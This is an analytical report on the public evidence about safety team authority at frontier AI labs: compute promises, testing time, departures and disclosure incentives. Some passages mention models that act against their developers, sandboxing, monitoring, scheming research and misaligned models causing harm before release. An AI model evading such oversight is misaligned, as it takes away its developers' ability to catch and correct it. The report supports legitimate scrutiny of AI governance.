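# Public indicators of safety team authority inside frontier AI companies

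## What authority means for a safety team, and what outsiders can see of it

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A frontier company's safety teams are the people whose job is to find, measure or reduce serious risks from its models, such as a model helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or acting against its developers' instructions. The number of these people varies widely between companies.

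A safety team's authority matters well beyond the company, because AI companies still make most of the decisions about what to train and when to release it. Outsiders are not in the meetings where a safety team objects to a launch, so they infer its authority from indicators, which are publicly observable facts such as a resignation or a delayed release. These inferences are less reliable than they look, partly because the company controls many of the facts.

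### Safety teams and the path of a model

Alignment researchers study how to make a model do what its developers intend, and how to notice when it doesn't. Their work can take years and often ends in a paper or a training method, so a launch can go ahead without them. Capability testers measure whether a particular model can do dangerous things, and they work on the launch schedule. A third group builds misuse safeguards (the filters, monitoring and account bans that keep users from getting harmful help) and continues working after release.

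OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, covers all of this work for one model. OpenAI concluded from its tests that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, a published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required tests and safeguards. That finding required stronger safeguards. A tester's result can therefore trigger obligations in a way that an alignment researcher's worry may not. A company's testing team can be powerful while its alignment team is powerless, so evidence about one team's authority does not show how much the other has.

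After training a model, a company deploys it internally, for use by its own staff and systems, and then releases it, though internal use often continues long afterwards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) assigns different safety work to each stage. During research, OpenAI confines models to sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). During internal deployment, it tests alignment and watches behaviour closely, and at release it adds protection against public misuse.

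Outsiders mostly see the last step, a model's launch. A safety team can lose an argument about whether to continue a training run, or whether staff should start using a model, without any public date slipping. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September 2026, argues for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If companies adopt that practice, safety teams will make some of their most important decisions months before there is a launch to delay, and outsiders may see even less of their authority.

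### Authority on paper and in practice

A safety team has authority if it can change what leadership decides. This is hard to observe because it requires knowing what leadership would have decided without the team. Suppose a company postpones a launch and says publicly that it did so because its testers found a problem. The testers had authority if the company would otherwise have launched on schedule, but not if a shortage of chips would have delayed the launch anyway.

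Formal authority is a power that a policy, charter or agreement grants, whether or not anyone has ever used it. Resources are the staff, computing power, time and access available to a team. Exercised authority means that a safety objection changed what the company did. A company can fund a large research group without ever asking its opinion on a launch, or write a veto into a policy and appoint someone who will never use it. A very influential team may leave little trace of its influence, because product managers who expect an objection fix the problem before anyone raises it.

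The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, and attributes the difference to information. In its model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she learns the facts herself only with probability E, while he learns them with probability e. When he knows the facts and she does not, she does best to approve his recommendation, as long as their interests do not clash too badly. He therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e.

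An overloaded or hurried superior rubber-stamps more proposals, which in the model helps the subordinate but may not help a safety team. If the people who built the product propose the launch, the superior will rubber-stamp their proposal. A short schedule also pushes e, the testers' chance of learning anything that would change the superior's mind, towards zero. This is the best reason to treat testing time as evidence about authority as well as about thoroughness.

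Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, are more sceptical of written powers. They argue that formal authority exists only at the top, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Any power further down rests on the boss's promise not to do so, which she keeps while the future benefit of being trusted outweighs what she gives up today. Whether the promise holds therefore depends on the case where she is most tempted to break it, not on the average one. A safety team might win twenty small arguments and then lose over the one flagship launch where delay would hurt the company most. On this reasoning, a power to stop a launch is worth more when it belongs to a board committee above the chief executive than when it belongs to a team below.

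Prosecutors have a similar problem with corporate compliance departments, which exist to keep a company within the law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2023) tells them to find out whether a programme exists only on paper. They are to ask whom the compliance staff report to, how senior they are and how quickly they turn over, whether management has refused requests for resources and on what grounds, and whether compliance concerns ever stopped or modified a deal. Nearly all of these questions also apply to AI safety teams. But a prosecutor deciding whether to bring charges can press a company for answers, including embarrassing ones about refused requests, while the public has to rely on whatever information happens to come out.

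### Seven indicators and where they come from

What surfaces about AI companies tends to fall under seven headings:

- Compute, the processing power that companies use to train, run and study models: how much goes to safety research, and how much the company promised.
- Testing time: how long testers have with a model before its release.
- Departures: who leaves the safety teams, and what reasons they give.
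- Headcount: how many people work on safety, and what share of the staff they make up.
- Stop powers: who can, on paper, delay or block a release or a training run.
- Reporting lines: whom the head of safety answers to, and who can dismiss that person.
- Announced delays: releases or training runs that the company says it held back for safety reasons.

Compute, testing time and headcount measure a safety team's resources, while stop powers and reporting lines are part of its formal authority. Departures are harder to classify because people resign over lost arguments, but also over pay, exhaustion or a better offer. An announced delay comes closest to showing exercised authority, but the company controls its wording and timing more completely than those of any other indicator.

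What outsiders can see depends largely on who reports it. In self-reports, meaning statements about their own conduct, companies and their leaders tend to disclose commitments, organisation charts, completed tests and objections that leadership heeded. They seldom mention the safety team's requests for chips that management turned down. Self-reports also often omit totals. For example, a company may announce one safety delay without disclosing how many its safety team asked for.

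Leaks have roughly the opposite slant. People leak quarrels, rushed tests and broken promises, but few risk their jobs to tell a reporter that a review went smoothly. Readers also often cannot tell how close an anonymous source was to the decision. Former employees who speak under their own names are easier to judge and may know about the disputes firsthand. But employees who were content mostly stayed, those who left know only what happened before they did, and confidentiality agreements or shares in the company can keep some of them quiet.

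False statements carry legal penalties in some documents, such as securities filings, sworn testimony and disclosures required by safety laws. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with such laws in mind. The company presents it as a public document about specific regulatory obligations and keeps its wider internal practices in a separate framework. Lawyers review texts of this kind, which makes both outright lies and voluntary admissions less likely. The framework lists model evaluations, outside research, expert advice and investigations of serious incidents as inputs to a risk assessment. Readers can learn from this list what the company commits to examine, but not how often a worrying assessment changed a launch.

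Outside evaluators can check the claims in a company's self-report, and some now work inside the companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under rules that cover the scope of the work, discussions with employees and the timing of publication. These evaluators are well placed to find a weak safeguard, but they may never learn who argued unsuccessfully for a stronger one.

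### When silence is bad news

All these sources involve selective disclosure, meaning that somebody publishes some facts and withholds others depending on what the facts show. A natural response is to assume the worst about whatever a company leaves out, and in 1981 two economists showed when that is right.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling closed boxes of apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows how many. He may stay silent or be vague, but he may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because if it held three apples he could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", they should conclude that it holds exactly six, because if it held seven he would have said seven. He gains nothing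 by being vague, so he states the true number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal data but cannot misreport it. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and treats anything missing as very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then picks the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that each fact left out is no better than the worst one shown. Outsiders can fairly read a company's blog post about its safety work the same way.

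The argument would apply to safety teams if everyone knew that a company kept a record of each safety objection and its outcome, and that it could cheaply publish the record in a form others could check. A company that kept the record private would then in effect be admitting that the record was bad.

Much of this fails in practice. Grossman's seller makes claims that buyers can verify afterwards, and backs them with a warranty. Grossman contrasts this with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to test. A promise to take safety seriously is similarly vague. A sentence in a securities filing is closer to a warranty, because someone is penalized if it turns out false.

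Milgrom noticed a deeper difficulty but set it aside. His model assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the firm's earnings, and one answer has become standard in the field. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) explains that a firm with no information cannot prove it has none, so a firm with bad news can pass for one that knows nothing.

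In the apple example, suppose, with invented numbers, that a share q of sellers have never counted their apples and that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Bertomeu and colleagues reproduce an equation for the cut-off, τ, below which informed sellers stay silent. With no disclosure cost, it becomes q × (50 − τ) = (1 − q) × τ²/200. If half the sellers have never counted, the cut-off is about 41 apples. Sellers who know they have more than 41 say so, everyone else is silent, and buyers value a silent seller's box at 41. The sellers who are hiding their count have about 21 apples on average, so they gain from silence. If only one seller in ten has never counted, the cut-off drops to 24. As that share approaches zero, so does the cut-off, which is Grossman's result.

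A safety team's record is uncertain in the same way. A company that announced no safety delays last year may have overruled its team five times, or the team may have had nothing to object to. An outsider who cannot tell which should think somewhat worse of the company, but not as much worse as the 1981 argument implies.

Another honest reason for a company to stay silent is that disclosure can harm it. Bertomeu and colleagues note that disclosure can bring lawsuits and give competitors information they can use, and they stress that outsiders do not know how large these harms are for a given firm. Explaining why a launch slipped, for example, might reveal what the model can do. Timing also makes disclosures harder to interpret. Kolb and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, model a sender who gets evidence about a changing situation and chooses when to release it. When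 the evidence is dated, the sender releases good news at once but holds bad news until it is stale. A company might likewise admit to an old dispute once the people and the policy have changed.

The argument can also break down if readers are naive, as *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) notes. In a simple experimental game, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and that many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. People who follow AI companies rarely get such feedback, and years can pass before outsiders learn whether a company was hiding something by staying silent.

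### How far one announcement should move a reader

The likelihood ratio measures how strong an observation is as evidence. It is the probability of the observation if the safety team is strong, divided by its probability if the team is weak. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the prior odds that the team is strong by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

The following figures are invented. Suppose that a strong team causes a safety delay in 40% of releases and a weak team in 10%, that companies truthfully announce every safety delay, and that a reader begins by thinking the two kinds of team equally likely. An announcement is four times as likely with a strong team as with a weak one, so it raises the probability of a strong team from 50% to 80%. A release without an announcement is less likely with a strong team (60%) than with a weak one (90%), so it lowers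 the probability from 50% to 40%. A reader who began at 20% would reach only 50% after an announcement.

Launches are also delayed for ordinary reasons, and blaming safety makes a company look better. If ordinary delays affect 30% of the remaining releases and companies present half of those as safety delays, a company with a strong team announces a safety delay in 49% of releases: the 40% actually delayed for safety plus 15% of the other 60%. With a weak team the figure is 23.5%, the 10% actually delayed for safety plus 15% of the other 90%. The ratio drops to about 2.1 and the posterior, the probability after the announcement, to about 68%. Relabelling helps a weak team's reputation more because there are more releases left to relabel.

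Differences in candour can make announcements even less informative. Suppose that nobody relabels anything, but a company with a weak team announces every safety delay while a company with a strong team announces only one in four, perhaps because it regards delays as routine. Both then announce a delay in 10% of releases. The ratio is 1, so the reader learns nothing about a team's strength from an announcement, even though every announcement is true. If both companies instead announce half their safety delays, the strong-team company announces a delay in 20% of releases and the weak-team company in 5%, which brings the ratio back to 4. Silence is still weaker evidence than it would be if they announced every delay.

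| How companies announce delays | Chance of announcement, strong team | Chance of announcement, weak team | Ratio | Probability of a strong team after an announcement | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every safety delay, truthfully | 40% | 10% | 4 | 80% | 40% |
| Half of ordinary delays presented as safety delays | 49% | 23.5% | 2.1 | 68% | 40% |
| Weak team's company announces all, strong team's one in four | 10% | 10% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
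| Both announce half | 20% | 5% | 4 | 80% | 46% |

Secrecy alone need not make an announcement less informative. Problems arise when a company's tendency to announce depends on the team's strength, or when the label is false, and an outsider usually cannot tell which row of the table applies. A reader who thinks all four rows equally likely should average the probabilities before taking their ratio. The averages are about 30% and 12%, which give a ratio near 2.5 and a posterior of about 71%.

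The same caution applies to combining several indicators. A reader can multiply two likelihood ratios only if, for a team of given strength, one observation does not make the other more likely. A resignation, a leak about it and a former colleague's post about the same quarrel amount to little more than one observation.

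## Computing power: OpenAI's 20 percent promise to its Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI also made an unusually specific commitment to give it 20 percent of the company's compute. Less than a year later the team no longer existed, and people close to it had told a reporter that it never received anything near that much.

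Compute is better evidence of a safety team's authority than most resources are, because it is scarce. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so any extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two. When a safety team gets more compute, leadership has usually turned down someone who wanted it for a product or a bigger model.

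Leike wanted a lot of compute for technical reasons. In August 2023 he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that more compute would improve the AI tools that help people judge other models' work and let researchers run automated studies of the largest models' internals. He hoped eventually to automate alignment research itself, when the team could use almost any number of chips.

### What OpenAI promised

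In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. The 20% was therefore a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and excluded any it might buy later. Leike told Wiblin that "secured" meant everything the company could already use or had ordered. In *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he told Filan that the four years end in mid-2027.

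OpenAI was less clear about who would get the compute. Near the top of the announcement, it introduced the team and dedicated the compute to "this effort". Further down, it dedicated the compute to the problem and said it expected many teams to contribute. Leike took the broader view when he spoke with Wiblin, saying that his team might develop a method and another team that was good at scaling things up might then use much of the compute. OpenAI described its safety work on existing products such as ChatGPT as separate, so chips for that work presumably don't count toward the 20 percent.

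These qualifications soon disappeared from descriptions of the promise. Wiblin himself introduced the interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computational resources, without mentioning a cut-off date. OpenAI had some reason to welcome the generous interpretation, since the announcement was also a job advertisement. Leike saw the promise as a sign that the company was serious, because nobody had forced it to make one, though nobody outside the company could enforce it.

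### How much 20 percent comes to

One person familiar with the team's work said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune report (Kahn, 2024). It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% each year for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

To see how far apart these are, suppose that OpenAI had 100,000 chips in hand or on order in July 2023 (an invented number) and that its total tripled each year, to 300,000 in the second year, 900,000 in the third and 2.7 million in the fourth. The growth rate is based on *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, in which Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. Spending is only a rough guide to chips, because prices change and orders take time to arrive.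 Over the four years, OpenAI would have 4 million chip-years, where a chip-year is one chip running for a year.

| What the promise might mean | Chips in year one | Chips in year four | Chip-years over four years | Share of all OpenAI's compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything, including later purchases | 20,000 | 540,000 | 800,000 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 total, every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 2% |
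| 5% of the July 2023 total, every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| 1% of the July 2023 total for three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 | 0.5% |

The top row shows what many people thought OpenAI had promised, and it is forty times the bottom row. Even if OpenAI had set aside 20,000 chips for the whole period, they would have made up less than 1% of its compute by the fourth year. One of Wiblin's listeners raised this problem within weeks of the announcement. Leike replied that the right comparison was with earlier spending on alignment, and that the promise was much more than a threefold increase on that. His comparison is fair for judging how much research the team could do, but the listener's is better for judging the team's standing against the people building more capable models.

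On the bottom row's schedule, a team that got 1% in its first year would be exactly on track, so nobody could show before 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise. That schedule would still have been a poor one for a team trying to solve its problem before much more capable models arrived. In Gan's baseline calibration, safety compute taken from customers comes early, so the resulting knowledge has more time to reduce later risks.

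### What the team received

Kahn's report appeared on 21 May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the remaining team of about 25 people. About half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work told him that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and between these reviews researchers could request "flex" compute, which was extra capacity for new projects. The sources said leadership routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

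People that close to the team could know what it requested and what it received, but they were less likely to know how often other teams' requests were refused or how much alignment work ran on other teams' budgets. Their six accounts also may not be independent, since colleagues on a small team would have shared frustrations and perhaps second-hand accounts of meetings. But they had little to gain by inventing the story. They told Kahn that they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back vested shares from former employees who criticised it.

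After resigning, Leike gave a milder version under his own name, writing on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Nine months earlier, he had told Wiblin he was fairly confident that the team would get even more than the promised amount if it had a good plan.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever did not come back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough political capital to argue for its chips. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The five sources' account implies that the team's compute depended heavily on Sutskever's standing with Altman. But if the shortage was there from the start, even Sutskever, a co-founder, could not get OpenAI to deliver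 the compute it had promised.

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI which, according to Tech Brew's summary, found that the team's share of compute was only around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. The investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and on notes that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, made while he worked at OpenAI. Amodei left before OpenAI made the promise, so the figure cannot have come from his notes. Tech Brew does not identify who supplied it. Anyone on the team could have known which chips its experiments ran on, but calculating the team's share would also require knowing OpenAI's total compute.

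The comparison also depends on which total the 1% to 2% refers to. Measured against the compute secured by July 2023, it is between a twentieth and a tenth of the headline promise. But if it refers to everything OpenAI was using in spring 2024, and that total had been tripling each year, the total would have been about two and a half times as large as in July 2023. Two percent of it would equal 5% of the July 2023 amount, just enough to satisfy the "5% a year" version of the promise. Accounting for the old hardware would lower the estimate, because older chips do less work per hour and a simple count of them would overstate the team's share.

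OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn. Quartz, which retold the story, got no immediate answer. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly to Leike's posts. They thanked him, wrote that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model, and favoured testing models in development over theoretical work on future ones. Kahn quotes nothing from them about the 20%. Tech Brew mentions no response from the company to the New Yorker's figure.

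OpenAI's silence about the team's share of compute is a worse sign than most corporate silences. Firms can sometimes claim they have nothing to disclose, as in Dye's account of why managers withhold information, but a company that sets compute budgets every quarter knows how much it gave a team. Publishing one percentage also would not have told competitors how many chips OpenAI owned. The company was facing several other controversies that week and may simply have wanted the story to go away, but it could easily have published a favorable number.

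Chips were scarce, so even an influential team would have had some requests refused. But leadership would have been much less likely to routinely refuse an influential team that was so far below the 20 percent OpenAI had publicly promised. There is strong evidence that the Superalignment team had little say over compute by early 2024. The evidence that OpenAI broke its promise is weaker, because OpenAI never said what would count as keeping it.

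### Why a compute share can mislead

Much of the work that makes models safer also makes them more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. Leike described it as the main way of aligning ChatGPT, and it also helped to make ChatGPT a product people wanted. A company could count such a training run as safety work, capabilities work or both.

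In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider the boundary of capabilities work too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They want to limit the compute that companies use to make models more capable. Because they expect companies to relabel work to escape the limit, they prefer to count doubtful cases as capabilities. This strict rule makes it harder for companies to exaggerate their safety compute, but it also understates how much some safety teams have.

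Compute says more about the standing of a team like Superalignment, whose research plan depended on it, than about the standing of a testing team, because some safety work needs very little compute. A tester may find a reason to stop a launch after a few days of ordinary use of a model, and the right to take that finding to the board requires no compute.

The biggest obstacle for outsiders trying to work out a safety team's share of compute is that companies rarely disclose how much they use in total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI use. What a company owns is a poor substitute, because some of them mostly rent from cloud providers. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI was using about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If a safety team had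 6% of OpenAI's compute at the bottom of that range, the same number of chips would be only 4% at the top.

### Anthropic's figure and what it would take to check one

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes a snapshot of how the company allocates compute. Anthropic tracks this because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that safety research took about 6% of the compute Anthropic spent on AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Counting only research and development done with AI, the share was about 12%.

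Anthropic considers these figures conservative. It left out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute used for its safety classifiers, which screen for misuse. It also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute does not measure its whole safety effort.

Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, while OpenAI's 20% was a share of all the compute it had secured, so the two are not comparable. The Anthropic figure is fairly believable, because a company making up a number to impress people would probably have picked a higher one. But Anthropic had a motive for publishing it. Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown days earlier, and the company said it would expect its numbers to shift if one happened. A single week may also be unrepresentative, since one big training run can push the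 safety share down.

Outsiders could not check the figure when it appeared. Anthropic chose the week, sorted the work and did the counting. It called the measurements prototypes and said it planned to have outside evaluators monitor them. It also acknowledged that comparisons between companies would need common methods and independent verification.

Comparable shares or commitments from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, or from OpenAI since 2023, are hard to find and may not exist. In August 2026, OpenAI said publicly that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That 20% is spent on monitoring models and gives safety researchers no budget for their own experiments.

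In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how a company could make a checkable disclosure. It would log every job with its owner, chip type and running time, convert the different chips to a common unit, separate capabilities work from the rest and estimate how much compute sat idle. It might publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of some randomly chosen non-capabilities projects. An outside auditor would verify the results, and the company would publish them where misreporting carries penalties, such as in its financial disclosures.

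Their example shows how much the reported share depends on the denominator and on what counts as safety. An imaginary company spends 66% of its compute on capabilities research (including 2% that serves customers but also feeds back into training), 4% on other research, 4% on misuse classifiers and 19% on other customer use, and leaves 7% idle. The company could truthfully report that non-capabilities research gets 4% of all its compute, or about 6% of its dedicated research compute. If it added the classifiers, it could report that 8% of all its compute goes to safety.

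Dean and Larsen think that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. They designed the scheme to verify a slowdown. If they mean 6% of total compute, the error may be small enough for measuring a capabilities share of 66%, but it would be larger than the imaginary company's entire compute budget for non-capabilities research.

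## Testing time before release: GPT-4o and the models that followed

A testing team can work with few chips, but it needs time with a nearly finished model before launch. On 13 May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and sound, after spending about a week testing it for catastrophic risks. Reporters later learned what the testers had asked for and how management had answered, which outsiders seldom find out.

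### Nine days in May 2024

OpenAI's leaders chose the launch date for GPT-4o. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that some safety staff felt pressured to rush through a new testing protocol to meet that date, according to three people familiar with the matter. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." The article also says OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun.

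A representative of the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave a milder account, also anonymously. He said that a week was enough to complete them, although the timing was "squeezed". He had anticipated the problem in April and agreed with company leaders, including Murati, that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which his team had already tested, if the new tests found anything alarming. The team then rehearsed, lined up human evaluators in several cities and warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews such results, that it would have little time to read them. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners, conceded that the launch had been stressful and said the company would allow more time in future.

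The Wall Street Journal added to the story in September, and Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) confirmed parts of it from their own sources in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*. One source said that the teams had nine days, worked more than 20 hours a day and pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for safety teams over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change. OpenAI wanted to launch before Google's developer conference on 14 May. OpenAI disputes this and says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

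The fallback plan gave the testers some authority over which version the public got, since a bad result would have changed it, but no authority over the release date. An executive who had delayed other launches refused to delay this one when a competitor's event made delay most damaging, which is when Baker, Gibbons and Murphy would expect an informal power to fail. The refusal is much better evidence than the nine days, because it shows both what the team wanted and what it got. But the detail of the plea comes from a single anonymous source.

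According to Kahn and colleagues, the testing was not entirely finished or verified at launch, though the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe. A safety researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, the ability to change people's views. OpenAI had rated this risk "medium", and its policy ruled out releasing a model rated "high". The company attributed the higher scores to a flaw in the later tests and eventually published a rating of "borderline medium". If OpenAI is right, the launch broke none of its rules. However, the company decided which result to trust only after it had released the model to the public.

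GPT-4o got much more than a week of testing overall. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes testing by more than 100 outside red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) from early March to late June. They tested mainly speech, and OpenAI held back some multimedia features at launch. The dispute was about the tests for catastrophic risk, the ones that could have stopped the release.

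### From months to days, and partly back again

OpenAI released o1-preview, its next major model, on 12 September 2024. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had worked with it for six days. One source told Kahn and colleagues that many teams under Murati thought o1 was not ready and that leadership overruled them. OpenAI responded with a statement in which two members of its board's safety committee praised the company's "rigorous evaluations".

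In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people, a mix of OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and that one current tester called the new pace "reckless". Some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities came to light only after two months of testing, according to TechBriefly, so a one-week test might have missed them.

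OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety work, said the company had struck "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. That month OpenAI revised its safety framework to rely more on automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews, because it now often updated models without retraining them from scratch.

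GPT-4o got only nine days of testing in 2024, so most of the drop from GPT-4's testing time came a year before the Financial Times described it. The comparison with GPT-4 makes the drop look more recent than it was.

For later models, the most specific figures concern outside testers. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, compiles them from testers' reports and from system cards, the safety reports that companies publish about their models. An AI model collected the figures and miclchen spot-checked them, but other documents support several of the entries. METR confirms that it got GPT-4.5 a week before release and had four weeks of access to GPT-5. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure as miclchen's for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest testing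 periods for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from the companies' answers to a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work, starting 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
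| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Whichever tester had longest | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026 | Whichever tester had longest | 2 to 3 weeks |

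The time OpenAI gave outside testers varied between models, from about a week with GPT-4.5 to three or four weeks with GPT-5 and then up to three with GPT-5.5. Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most risks. METR's access to GPT-5 began exactly 20 business days before the release, and no other entry in the table comes as close to that figure. By July 2026, however, some testers were telling reporters that their testing time had fallen from weeks to days, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

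Small differences between these figures mean little, because people count time differently. OpenAI's system card lists 15 days for METR's work on o3, while METR reports three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days. Companies may also keep changing a model after giving it to testers. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests.

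A bigger problem is that the time outside testers get is weak evidence about the company's own safety team, which may have had the model for months. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing windows are short because companies grant access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". A company might deny outsiders time because it trusts its own testers, or because it ignores both groups. Anthropic's windows are among the shortest in the table, yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it a B for governance and accountability and gave OpenAI a C. The reviewers could be wrong, but anyone who ranks safety teams by outside testing time has to explain why the grades don't match that ranking.

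Testing done before release may still come after a company's own staff have started using the model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after many of its own teams had begun using it. Meta reported the opposite order for its Muse Spark model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should start testing during training or internal tests, because a misaligned model could already do harm at those stages. If companies do this, a long window just before launch will matter less.

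### The gap between a release and its safety report

Information about how long a model was tested usually comes from the company or the testers, but anyone can count the days from when the public could first use a model to the date of its safety report. GPT-4o became available on 13 May 2024, and its system card is dated 8 August, 87 days later. The card covers speech features that OpenAI had held back, which may explain part of the delay, but people had been using the text version since May.

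Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users on 25 March 2025 as an experimental version and published a model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later, in mid-April. The general release followed in June, so counting from that date would make the model card two months early. The date of first public use is a better starting point because a company can shrink the gap considerably by choosing what to call a release.

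By 2026, the gap between a model's release and the publication of its system card had almost disappeared at two of the largest companies. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and published its system card the same day. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, according to Forkast, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* gives the same date for its contribution to the system card. METR (2026) had published its own evaluation on 26 June, 13 days before the public release.

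| Model | First public use | Safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | None |

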